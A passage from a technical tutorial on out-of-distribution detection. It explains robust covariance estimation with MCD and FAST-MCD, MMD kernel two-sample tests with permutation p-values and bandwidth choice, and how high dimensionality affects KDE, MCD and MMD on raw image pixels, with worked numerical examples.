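A simpler criterion, such as the sum of the variances, would depend on the units. If one measurement is in millimetres and another in kilometres, the one in millimetres dominates the sum. Changing the units multiplies every subset's determinant by the same factor, so the same subset still has the smallest determinant. Hubert and colleagues show in their 2017 review that this holds for every reversible linear change of coordinates, including rotations, and that the resulting distances stay the same.

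Rousseeuw introduced MCD together with the minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE), which is defined through the smallest ellipsoid that covers $h$ of the points (Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*). The two are equally robust, but the MVE estimate converges more slowly as data accumulate. MVE was nevertheless more popular in the 1990s. In *Fast Computation of the Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*, Pesch (1998) suggested that this might be because MCD lacked fast algorithms.

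### How many outliers it can withstand

The breakdown value of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the mean of $n$ values it is $1/n$, because replacing a single value can move the mean anywhere.

MCD can break down in two ways. If fewer than $h$ genuine points remain, every subset of size $h$ contains an outlier, and distant outliers can carry the estimate anywhere. This takes $n-h+1$ replacements. The estimate can also collapse. Any $d$ points lie on a common flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Moving $h-d$ other points onto that surface creates a subset of size $h$ with no volume at all, and MCD must select it. If no such surface contains more than $d$ of the original points, the breakdown value is

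$$\frac{\min(n-h+1,\; h-d)}{n}$$

A larger $h$ makes collapse harder but reduces the number of outliers MCD can withstand. The best compromise is $h = (n+d+1)/2$, rounded down. This gives $h = 4$ for the six values, so MCD withstands two outliers but not three. For the Philips data it gives $h = 343$ and a breakdown value of 49.3%. No estimate of spread that transforms correctly when the coordinates change can have a higher breakdown value on such data.

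A high breakdown value guarantees only that the error stays bounded. Croux and Haesbroeck (1999), in *Influence function and efficiency of the minimum covariance determinant scatter matrix estimator*, worked out how a small fraction of outliers at a given point changes the estimated spread. For Gaussian data, sufficiently distant outliers do not move the centre, but they still change the variances by a fixed amount, because $h$ stays the same when outliers replace genuine points and the subset has to reach further into the tails of the genuine data. With one measurement and $h = n/2$, if 10% of the data are distant outliers, the estimated standard deviation is about 12% too high, whether the outliers lie 10 or 10,000 standard deviations away. The ordinary standard deviation would be about three times the true value if they all lay at 10, and about 3,000 times if they all lay at 10,000.

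### Correction and reweighting

The most compact half of a dataset is naturally less spread out than the whole. MCD therefore multiplies the covariance of the subset by a consistency factor, chosen so that the estimate is right for a large Gaussian sample. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of data in the subset, the factor is

$$c = \frac{\alpha}{F_{d+2}(q_\alpha)}$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom lies, and $F_{d+2}(q_\alpha)$ is the probability that a chi-square variable with $d+2$ degrees of freedom lies below that value. For four values out of six, the factor is 3.6 for the variance and 1.9 for the standard deviation. The distance of 30 falls from 96 standard deviations to 50. Software usually adds a further correction for small samples, as Mächler (2024), in *covMcd()*, describes for a widely used implementation.

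The correction removes the bias but not the extra variance from ignoring up to half of the data. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, which is the variance of the ordinary estimate divided by that of the MCD estimate on clean Gaussian data. An efficiency of 6% means that MCD needs about 17 times as much data for the same precision.

A reweighting step recovers some of the lost precision. It computes each data point's distance from the raw MCD estimate, keeps all points within the chi-square cut-off, and calculates their ordinary mean and covariance, again with a consistency factor. According to *RobPy* (2024), which describes a Python package, users almost always add this step. Reweighting does not lower the breakdown value. The table gives the efficiencies that Hubert and colleagues (2017) report for the estimated variances on large Gaussian samples.

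| Estimate | 2 measurements | 10 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Raw MCD, half of the data | 6% | 20.5% |
| Raw MCD, three-quarters of the data | 26.2% | 45.9% |
| Half of the data, then reweighting | 45.5% | 82% |

Many analysts set $h$ to three-quarters of $n$, which lowers the breakdown value to about 25%. In 2008 Hubert and colleagues considered this sufficient for most applications, because outlier shares of 10% are common but much larger ones are rarer. With reweighting and ten measurements, this choice is 88% efficient for the spread and 94% efficient for the centre.

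The choice of $h$ still matters after reweighting, because the raw estimate determines which points pass the cut-off. Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, demonstrate this with six measurements on each of 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes, using a fast approximation to MCD. Reweighting kept 79 notes when the raw estimate used 53, and 82 when it used 75. With Li and Jin's own rule, which chooses $h$ from the data, the raw estimate used 85 notes and reweighting kept 85. Nobody knows which notes are truly outliers, so the comparison cannot show which result is best.

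The chi-square cut-off is approximate because it assumes a large Gaussian sample, and Hubert and colleagues warn that it often flags too many points. For a detector of new inputs, setting the threshold on held-out data can avoid this problem.

### FAST-MCD

Checking every subset is feasible only for tiny datasets. The Philips data have roughly $10^{202}$ subsets of size 343. Before 1999, algorithms could handle a few hundred data points with a few measurements each. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's FAST-MCD made larger problems practical by repeatedly improving a subset instead of checking every possible subset.

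The algorithm starts from a small random sample of $d+1$ points, just enough to define a covariance matrix with a non-zero determinant. (If the determinant happens to be zero, it adds more points.) It calculates the Mahalanobis distance of all $n$ points from this sample and takes the $h$ nearest as its first subset. It then applies the concentration step, or C-step:

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the current subset.
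2. Calculate the distance of all $n$ points from that mean, using that covariance.
3. Make the $h$ nearest points the new subset.

Suppose the random sample from the six values is 30 and 31, the worst possible choice. Their mean is 30.5, and the four nearest values are 31, 30, 10.3 and 10.1, with a variance of 137.5. The mean of those four is 20.35, which is slightly further from 31 than from 10.0, so 10.0 replaces 31 and the variance falls to 98.7. The mean of the new four is 15.1, and the four values nearest to it are the genuine ones. Their variance is 0.043, and further steps change nothing.

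The determinant can never rise. To see why, define for any subset $H$, centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ the quantity

$$L(H,\mu,\Sigma) = \ln\det\Sigma + \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\in H}(x_i-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu)$$

This measures how badly a Gaussian with that centre and covariance fits the subset. For a given subset, the best-fitting centre and covariance are the subset's own mean and covariance (dividing by $h$). With these, the average squared distance is exactly $d$, so $L = \ln\det\Sigma + d$. If the C-step goes from subset $H_1$ to subset $H_2$, then

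$$\ln\det\Sigma_1 + d = L(H_1,\mu_1,\Sigma_1) \;\ge\; L(H_2,\mu_1,\Sigma_1) \;\ge\; L(H_2,\mu_2,\Sigma_2) = \ln\det\Sigma_2 + d$$

The inequality on the left holds because $H_2$ consists of the points with the smallest distances, while the centre and covariance stay the same. The inequality on the right holds because $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ fit $H_2$ best, so $\det\Sigma_2 \le \det\Sigma_1$. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) uses the same reasoning to extend the C-step to data in which each observation is a table of numbers. According to *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024), Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's original proof relied on a uniqueness result that Grübel published in 1988.

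The determinant falls whenever the mean or covariance changes, and there are finitely many subsets, so the steps must eventually stop. But they may stop at a subset that another step can't improve, even though it doesn't have the smallest determinant. Take the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, again with $h = 4$. The best subset is 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a variance of 1.7. If the random sample is 10 and 11, the four values nearest to its mean are 2, 3, 10 and 11, which have a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 21.7. These are also the four values nearest to 6.5, so the algorithm stops there.

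FAST-MCD reduces this risk by trying many random samples. The program in *rrcov* draws 500 by default, takes two C-steps from each, and keeps the ten results with the smallest determinants. It repeats C-steps on only these ten until their determinants stop falling, then returns the result with the smallest determinant. Two steps are enough to choose the ten because many of the starts that lead to the best subset already have a small determinant by then. For small datasets, the result is typically the exact MCD, but this isn't guaranteed.

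Small random samples are much more likely than large ones to be free of outliers. In the Philips data, about 31% of random samples of ten parts contain none of the 75 deviating parts, whereas a random sample of 343 would almost always contain some. This advantage shrinks as the number of measurements grows. With 50 measurements and 20% outliers, only about one in 90,000 samples of 51 points is free of outliers, so 500 draws would probably produce none. A starting sample that contains some outliers can still lead to the right subset, as the six values showed, but one can no longer count on it. A later algorithm, DetMCD, replaces the random samples with six fixed starting estimates and runs faster.

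For larger datasets, FAST-MCD does most of its searching on a sample. By default, the implementation that Mächler documents splits datasets of 600 or more points into at most five groups of about 300. It searches each group, pools the groups, and improves the best candidates on the pooled data before moving to the full dataset. With 132,402 points and six measurements, for example, the early stages would use only 1,500 points, and only the best candidate would go through at most four C-steps on the full data.

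### Clean training data

MCD protects the estimates of centre and spread from outliers in the training data. An OOD input that arrives after training cannot distort those estimates, so it cannot mask itself. If the training data had been only 9.8, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.3, a new input of 30 would have been about 96 ordinary standard deviations from the ordinary mean, and MCD would not have been needed to detect it.

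On clean data, MCD offers little benefit and is somewhat less precise than the ordinary estimate. Li and Jin prove that when there are no outliers, the fraction of data selected by their rule for setting $h$ tends to one as the sample grows, so MCD approaches the ordinary estimate. On 100 genuine banknotes, the rule set $h = 99$ and 95 notes remained after reweighting, compared with 91 when $h$ was 53 or 75.

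The case for MCD therefore depends on how contaminated the training data are. Images scraped from the web may include many that are wrong or mislabelled, while a carefully checked collection may have almost none. MCD also cannot distinguish errors from rare but legitimate examples. If 5% of the training photographs were taken at night, MCD may exclude them as outliers, and the detector would then flag night photographs. Whether that is desirable depends on how well the classifier handles them.

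### One cloud at a time

MCD also assumes that the genuine data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle. Data from a survey of the night sky by astronomers at the California Institute of Technology did not fit this assumption. The data covered 132,402 celestial objects after physically impossible entries were removed. On six of the variables, the ordinary Mahalanobis distances looked like those of one homogeneous population, but the MCD distances showed a majority within the cut-off and a separate group between 8 and 16. The astronomers found that the majority were mainly stars and the other group mainly galaxies.

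This worked as exploratory analysis but would have failed as OOD detection. Stars and galaxies are both in-distribution for a classifier trained to distinguish them, but a single MCD fit would flag nearly every galaxy as an outlier.

The ordinary mean and covariance do no better with separate classes. In the earlier example of 1,000 training points split between two bell curves centred on −5 and 5, the overall mean is close to 0. An input at 0 therefore has a Mahalanobis distance near 0 and is rated as highly typical, even though almost no training data lies near it. MCD with $h = 501$ would select the points from one curve plus a single point from the other, and would treat the second curve as outliers. KDE, with a suitable bandwidth, would assign a high density to both curves and a low density to the gap between them.

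The remedy for a classifier is to fit MCD separately to the training data of each class. An input's score is then its smallest distance to any class, so the detector flags it only if it is far from all of them. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same smallest-distance score to network features but estimates the centres and covariances of all classes jointly. Separate fits still assume that each class is one elliptical cloud, which may be wrong for a class such as "ship" that includes both container ships and sailing boats. *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) relaxes this assumption by combining a variant of MCD with kernels.

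Separate fits also leave less data for each estimate. MCD requires more than $2d$ points, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than $5d$ to avoid excessive noise. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is enough for the 512 features of a ResNet-18, where the recommendation is more than 2,560. It is too few for the 3,072 pixel values, which require more than 6,144 images unless MCD is regularised.

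## Maximum Mean Discrepancy as a two-sample test, 2006 to 2012

Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) compares whole samples instead of scoring single inputs. It is the basis of a two-sample test, which decides whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues introduced the test in 2006 in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*. Their longer 2012 article, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, added proofs and further experiments.

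### The largest difference in means

If two distributions differ, the average of some function differs between them. If one distribution is more spread out, for example, the average of $x^2$ may be larger. Nobody knows in advance which function will show the difference, so MMD searches a whole class $G$ of functions and takes the largest gap:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \max_{g \in G}\big(\text{mean of } g \text{ under } P - \text{mean of } g \text{ under } Q\big)$$

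The choice of $G$ determines which differences MMD detects. If $G$ contained every function, it would include one that equals 1 on every training image and −1 on every new image, so any two samples would look completely different. If $G$ contained only straight lines with a slope between −1 and 1, MMD would measure only the difference between the two means.

Gretton and colleagues take $G$ to be a set of smooth functions built from a kernel $k$. Each function is a weighted sum of bumps, $g(t) = \sum_i a_i k(z_i, t)$, or a limit of such sums, and its size $\lVert g \rVert$, defined by $\lVert g \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j)$, is at most 1. With a Gaussian kernel, this size limit keeps the values of $g$ between −1 and 1 and restricts how fast $g$ can change. At two points a tenth of a bandwidth apart, its values differ by at most about 0.1, so $g$ cannot be high at each training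 image and low at a new image right beside it.

### The distance between mean embeddings

One can find the maximum without searching. The functions in the class belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which has an inner product, a generalisation of the dot product. Each input $x$ corresponds to the bump $k(x,\cdot)$ in this space, and the inner product of the bumps at $x$ and $y$ is $k(x,y)$. The inner product of a function $g$ in the space with the bump at $x$ is $g(x)$.

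Averaging the bumps over a distribution gives its kernel mean embedding:

$$\mu_P(t) = \text{average of } k(x,t) \text{ over } x \text{ drawn from } P$$

The mean of $g$ under $P$ is then the inner product $\langle g, \mu_P\rangle$, and the difference between the two means is $\langle g, \mu_P - \mu_Q\rangle$. For a $g$ of size at most 1, this is largest when $g$ points in the same direction as $\mu_P - \mu_Q$, and the maximum is the length of that difference. MMD is therefore the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring and expanding it, as one would expand $(a-b)^2$, gives

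$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. Squared MMD is the average similarity within each distribution, added together, minus twice the average similarity between them.

With $n$ training inputs $x_i$ and $m$ new inputs $y_j$, the unbiased estimate replaces these averages with averages over pairs:

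$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

Suppose the samples are {0, 1} and {3, 4}, and the kernel is $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, so the bandwidth is 1. The two points in each sample have a similarity of 0.607. The four similarities between the samples are 0.011 (0 and 3), 0.0003 (0 and 4), 0.135 (1 and 3) and 0.011 (1 and 4), and their average is 0.039. The estimate is $0.607 + 0.607 - 2 \times 0.039 = 1.13$.

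The biased estimate also counts the similarity of each point to itself, which is 1, and divides by $n^2$ and $m^2$. In this example it is 1.53. It equals the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the two samples, so it is never negative, but it is too high on average. The unbiased estimate can be negative when the samples are alike.

The function that achieves the maximum is called the witness function. It is proportional to the average similarity to the first sample minus the average similarity to the second. In the example, it equals 0.65 at 0, 0.59 at 1, −0.59 at 3 and −0.65 at 4. Its means on the two samples are 0.618 and −0.618, which differ by 1.236, the square root of 1.53.

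### Characteristic kernels

With some kernels, two different distributions can have the same mean embedding, which makes their MMD zero. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that the linear kernel $k(x,y) = xy$ retains only the mean of a distribution, while the kernel $(xy+1)^2$ retains the mean and the variance. With the second kernel, a bell curve and a sharply peaked distribution with the same mean and variance have an MMD of zero.

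A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. To see why in one dimension, let $\varphi_P(\omega)$ be the average of $e^{i\omega x}$ under $P$, which combines the averages of $\cos(\omega x)$ and $\sin(\omega x)$. Squared MMD can then be written as

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \int \lvert \varphi_P(\omega) - \varphi_Q(\omega)\rvert^2\, w(\omega)\, d\omega, \qquad w(\omega) \propto e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

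The weight $w(\omega)$ is positive at every frequency $\omega$, so the integral is zero only if the two distributions have the same averages at every frequency. Those averages determine a distribution completely.

However, the weight is tiny at high frequencies. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and Fukumizu (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, point out that distributions can lie close together in the embedding when they differ at high frequencies. Suppose $P$ is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and $Q$ has the same density multiplied by $1 + \sin(\omega x)$, which adds a ripple of frequency $\omega$. With a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is 0.10 when $\omega = 1$ and 0.00007 when $\omega = 5$. The second value is positive, as the theory requires, but detecting it would take a very large sample.

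### The permutation test

An estimate such as 1.13 means little without knowing how large it could be by chance. It also depends on the units of similarity. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies squared MMD by the same constant, so values from different kernels are not comparable. The permutation test deals with both problems by comparing the estimate with values from the same data after shuffling:

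1. Calculate squared MMD for the training sample and the new batch.
2. Pool all the inputs and randomly divide them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate squared MMD for these groups, and repeat for a total of $B$ shuffles.
4. Count the shuffles $b$ whose value is at least as large as the original, and calculate the p-value $(b+1)/(B+1)$.
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most a chosen level, often 5%.

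If both samples come from the same distribution, every division of the pooled data is equally likely, so the original value is no more likely than any other to be the largest. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) stresses that this property controls false alarms at any sample size, without approximations that need a lot of data.

The added 1 in the formula counts the original division. Phipson and Smyth (2010) found in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that published genetic studies often left it out. Without it, a 5% test with 20 shuffles has a false alarm rate of 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, omitting it would give about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

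Very small samples cannot give a small p-value. There are six ways to assign two of the four points 0, 1, 3 and 4 to the first group, but swapping the groups does not change MMD, so only three divisions are distinct:

| Division | Squared MMD (unbiased) |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 1.13 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | −0.65 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | −0.48 |

The original division has the largest value, so the p-value is 1/3. Moving the second sample to {1000, 1001} raises the estimate only to 1.21 and leaves the p-value at 1/3, because there are still only three divisions. With three points in each sample, there are ten distinct divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four points in each, there are 35 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least four points per sample when the samples are of equal size.

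Gretton and colleagues also derived a threshold that requires no shuffling and holds for every distribution. For two samples of size $n$ and a Gaussian kernel, the test raises an alarm if the biased estimate of MMD reaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false alarm rate. This threshold is very cautious. At $\alpha = 5\%$ and with fewer than 12 points per sample, it exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, the largest value that MMD can take with this kernel.

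Their 2012 experiments compared gene activity in normal and tumour tissue, using samples of 25 tissues with 12,600 measurements per tissue. The MMD test with the cautious threshold missed the difference between the two kinds of tissue in all 1,000 repetitions. A version that estimated its threshold by resampling the pooled data missed it in 1.0% and raised a false alarm in 4.5% of the comparisons between samples of the same kind. An older test based on a network of nearest points missed the difference in 2.8%. A density estimate from 25 points in 12,600 dimensions would be worthless, so testing for a difference can be much easier than estimating either density. However, MMD also loses power in high dimensions when the difference is subtle.

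### What a controlled false alarm rate promises

If the new batch and the training sample are independent draws from the same distribution, the permutation test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. At that rate, a system that tests a batch every hour would raise about 36 false alarms a month. The probability that a batch is in-distribution depends on how often OOD batches occur, so the p-value does not measure that probability.

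The permutation test's guarantee on false alarms fails if the inputs are not independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one video may all show the same car, so they contain hardly more information than one photograph. The test treats them as a thousand separate observations and will almost certainly raise an alarm, even if that car is typical of the training data. With learned features, the reference sample should also consist of images held out from training, as when setting a detector's threshold.

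Controlling false alarms doesn't guarantee high power, which is the probability of an alarm when there is a real difference. With a characteristic kernel, the power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the samples grow. But Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can guarantee high power against every possible difference at a fixed sample size. For example, suppose $Q$ is the uniform distribution over 10,000 images drawn from $P$. $Q$ differs from $P$, but a sample of 100 images from $Q$ contains no repeats about 61% of the time, and a sample without repeats looks just like 100 images from $P$. With a million images, this happens 99.5% of the time. A batch that passes the test may therefore still come from a different distribution.

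A large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant. If cats make up 10% of the training images and 10.5% of the new ones, MMD with a characteristic kernel will eventually detect the change, though the shift may have no effect on the classifier's accuracy.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The unbiased estimate approaches zero for both very small and very large bandwidths. With a tiny bandwidth, every point resembles only itself. With a huge one, all points look alike. The samples {0, 1} and {3, 4} show both effects:

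| Bandwidth | Squared MMD (unbiased) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 1.13 |
| 2.5 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.08 |

The usual compromise is the median rule, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled data. Here the six distances are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the bandwidth is 2.5. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, halve the median squared distance before taking the square root, and note that other researchers do not. The earliest use they knew of was from 2009, but Gretton and colleagues had already used the rule in their 2006 paper. The rule has little theoretical support, but *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) still uses it, and calls it the standard in empirical studies because it performs well in practice.

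The median rule works badly when the difference between the samples is much finer than their overall spread. In the fast-ripple example, the median distance is about 0.95, so the rule gives almost the same bandwidth that produced a squared MMD of 0.00007. A bandwidth of 0.2 gives 0.043. With 1,000 observations per sample, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0008 from chance at either bandwidth, so the test would detect the ripple easily with the narrow kernel and almost never with the median rule's kernel. Image data with many classes carry a similar risk. With ten equally common classes, nine in ten pairs of images come from different classes, so the median mostly reflects the distances between classes and may be too large to reveal a change within one. Later methods learn the kernel from data instead.

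Setting the bandwidth from the pooled data keeps the permutation test valid, because shuffling doesn't change the pooled median. Setting it from the reference sample alone treats the two samples differently, although the effect should be small when that sample is large. Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* documents both options in the Alibi Detect software and recommends reducing the dimension of the data before running the test.

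### Quadratic cost

The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, which *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) names as the main disadvantage of such tests. Comparing 1,000 training images with 1,000 new ones involves about 2 million distinct pairs. For CIFAR-10 pixels, that means about 6 billion squared differences. Using all 50,000 training images raises the number of pairs to 1.3 billion. Every shuffle reuses the same table of similarities and only changes which entries belong to which group, so the similarities don't have to be recomputed.

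Gretton and colleagues also proposed an estimate whose computing time grows in proportion to the sample size. It divides the observations into small blocks of two training inputs and two new inputs, calculates squared MMD in each block, and averages the results. It uses each observation only once, so it can process a stream of data without storing it. However, it is much noisier than the full estimate. In the ripple example with 1,000 observations per sample, its standard deviation would be about 0.024, compared with 0.0008 for the full estimate. In three of the four datasets on which they compared computing requirements, the faster estimate needed far less computation for a given error rate, but also far more data. It suits systems with plenty of inputs and little computing time, but small batches need the full calculation.

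### A batch of one input

Gretton and colleagues describe outlier detection as a two-sample test in which the second sample contains a single observation. The unbiased estimate does not exist in this case, because it would divide by $m - 1 = 0$. The biased estimate for a single input $x$ is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2_b(x) = k(x,x) + C - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j)$$

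$C$ depends only on the training data, so it is the same for every new input. With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)$ is always 1. The only part that varies is the average similarity between $x$ and the training points, which is the KDE density apart from a constant factor:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2_b(x) = 1 + C - 2h^d(2\pi)^{d/2}\,\hat f(x)$$

Here $h$ is the bandwidth of both methods and $d$ is the number of dimensions. A lower density always means a higher MMD, so the two methods rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. Cruz Cortés and Scott (2015), in *Sparse Approximation of a Kernel Mean*, treat KDE and the mean embedding as two cases of the kernel mean and speed up both with the same algorithm.

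For the training points 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 with a bandwidth of 0.5, $C$ is 0.513. The squared MMD is 0.31 for an input at 1.8 and 1.51 for one at 4.0. The estimated density is about 210 times lower at 4.0 than at 1.8, while the squared MMD is about five times higher, but 4.0 is the more unusual input by both scores.

The permutation test for one input also reduces to KDE. It swaps the input with each training point in turn, and the p-value depends only on how the input's density ranks among the leave-one-out densities of the pooled points. The input at 4.0 has the lowest of the five densities, so its p-value is 1/5. A p-value of 5% or lower requires at least 19 training points.

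MMD is also related to the Mahalanobis distance. With the linear kernel $k(x,y) = x^\top y$, the squared MMD between a single input and the training data is the input's squared Euclidean distance from the training mean. With $k(x,y) = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y$, it is the squared Mahalanobis distance, whose mean and covariance MCD estimates robustly. For single inputs, the three methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity and how they treat outliers in the training data.

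### What a batch adds

MMD and KDE remain related for larger batches. Gretton and colleagues show that the integrated squared difference between two KDE densities is a special case of the biased squared MMD. For Gaussian kernels, the MMD bandwidth is $\sqrt{2}$ times the KDE bandwidth. To estimate the true density, KDE needs a bandwidth $h$ that shrinks as data accumulate. MMD only tests whether two samples differ, so it can keep the same kernel, which makes the test more sensitive. With a fixed kernel and samples of size $n$ and $m$, the smallest detectable difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n+m}$. With a shrinking kernel, it is also multiplied by $h^{-d/2}$, which is 32 for $h = 0.5$ in $d = 10$ dimensions.

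Testing a batch of inputs with MMD can reveal a difference even when a density score rates the novel inputs as more typical than the training data. In the earlier example, the training data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the novel inputs follow one with standard deviation 0.5. With a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD between the two distributions is 0.061. For two samples of 100, chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.008, so the test would usually detect the change.

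The advantage shrinks quickly if only part of the batch is OOD. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ comes from $Q$ and the rest from $P$, the batch's mean embedding is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_P + \varepsilon\mu_Q$. Its distance from $\mu_P$ is $\varepsilon$ times the distance between $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$, so the squared MMD is multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$. Suppose the training data follow the same bell curve and the OOD inputs lie 100 standard deviations away, so that the squared MMD between the two distributions is 1.15. If 10% of a batch of 1,000 is OOD, the squared MMD is about 0.012, far above the chance variation of 0.0008. If 1% is OOD, it is about 0.0001 and the test will usually miss it. A KDE detector with a 5% false alarm rate would flag all ten OOD inputs and about 50 ordinary ones.

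Alibi Detect returns a single yes or no for each batch. The witness function shows where the batch has too many or too few inputs, but not which inputs are OOD. Gretton and colleagues give an example that compares a bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which has the same mean and variance but a sharper peak and longer tails. The witness function is lowest at the centre, where the Laplace distribution has a higher density than the bell curve. If the bell curve were the training data and the batch came from the Laplace distribution, the inputs near the centre would contribute most to the alarm, even though training inputs are most common there.

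## What high dimension does to the three tools on raw images

A CIFAR-10 image in pixel form is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. All three methods have trouble in such a space, partly because they need far more training data than anyone has, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Some of the trouble would remain even with unlimited data, because an image can look nothing like the training images and still lie where their density is high.

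### How much data KDE needs

In $d$ dimensions, the squared bias of a density estimate is still proportional to $h^4$, but the variance is now proportional to $1/(nh^d)$. The bandwidth that balances the two, and the mean squared error that results, are

$$h \propto n^{-1/(4+d)}, \qquad \text{error} \propto n^{-4/(4+d)}$$

Halving the error therefore takes $2^{(4+d)/4}$ times as much data:

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the error |
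|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 11 times |
| 30 | 360 times |
| 100 | 67 million times |
| 3,072 | $2^{769}$ times, or about $3 \times 10^{231}$ |

Extra images would barely change the estimate. With a thousand times as many, the best bandwidth in 3,072 dimensions would shrink by only 0.2%.

These figures give only the rate of improvement. Silverman also calculated that estimating the peak of a Gaussian density with a typical error of about 32% takes 4 observations in one dimension and 842,000 in ten. By the same calculation, the number for 3,072 dimensions has more than 5,000 digits.

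KDE gives near training points more weight than far ones, but in high dimensions the distances between points become more similar, an effect called distance concentration. Two random points from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction are on average 1.13 apart in one dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.85. In 3,072 dimensions they are on average 78.4 apart, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. The nearest of 50,000 training points is then only about 5% closer to a new point than a typical training point is.

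### Images near a lower-dimensional surface

The usual reply is that photographs occupy very little of pixel space. Choosing pixel values at random produces static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and a scene changes in a limited number of ways as the object, light or camera moves. Images may therefore lie near a surface with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, just as Bishop's pipeline data lie on two-dimensional sheets.

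If the data lie exactly on a smooth surface with $m$ dimensions, the error in estimating their density along the surface falls as $n^{-4/(4+m)}$. KDE doesn't require the surface's location because it uses only distances to training points, and short distances along a smooth surface are almost the same as straight-line distances through the surrounding space.

This helps a great deal, but perhaps not enough. With a 30-dimensional surface, halving the error of an estimate based on 50,000 images would still take 18 million images. Real images also lie near the surface rather than exactly on it, because cameras add noise to every pixel. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a new camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which a person would hardly notice. This raises the squared distance to every training image by about $3{,}072 \times 0.02^2 = 1.23$. With a bandwidth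 of 0.5, the estimated density falls by a factor of about 12, although the image's content is the same. An ordinary photograph of a new kind of object, meanwhile, may lie as close to the surface as the training images do.

### MCD with too few images

MCD needs a subset size $h$ greater than $d$, because otherwise every subset's covariance matrix has a determinant of zero. For one class of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images, the subset must contain at least 3,073, well over half of the class. This reduces the protection against outliers, so the highest possible breakdown value is 19%, at $h = 4{,}036$, compared with nearly 50% when images are plentiful. With the common choice of three-quarters of the data, it is 13.6%.

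The estimate would also be noisy, since 5,000 images are far short of the 15,360 that Hubert and colleagues' rule of five per dimension requires. For Gaussian data, even the ordinary covariance of 5,000 clean images understates the spread in many directions, so new images of the same kind have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 8,000 instead of 3,072. The chi-square cut-off for the squared distance is about 3,230, so it would flag practically every new image. With 15,360 images, the average would still be 25% too high. A threshold set on held-out images would correct the false alarm rate, but the detector would still give too much weight to directions whose spread it had underestimated.

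One workaround is to subtract each class's mean and estimate a single covariance matrix from all 50,000 images, about 16 per dimension. This assumes that every class varies in the same way. Pooling the classes also doesn't help on MNIST, where some pixels near the edge are black in every training image, so the determinant is zero however many images there are.

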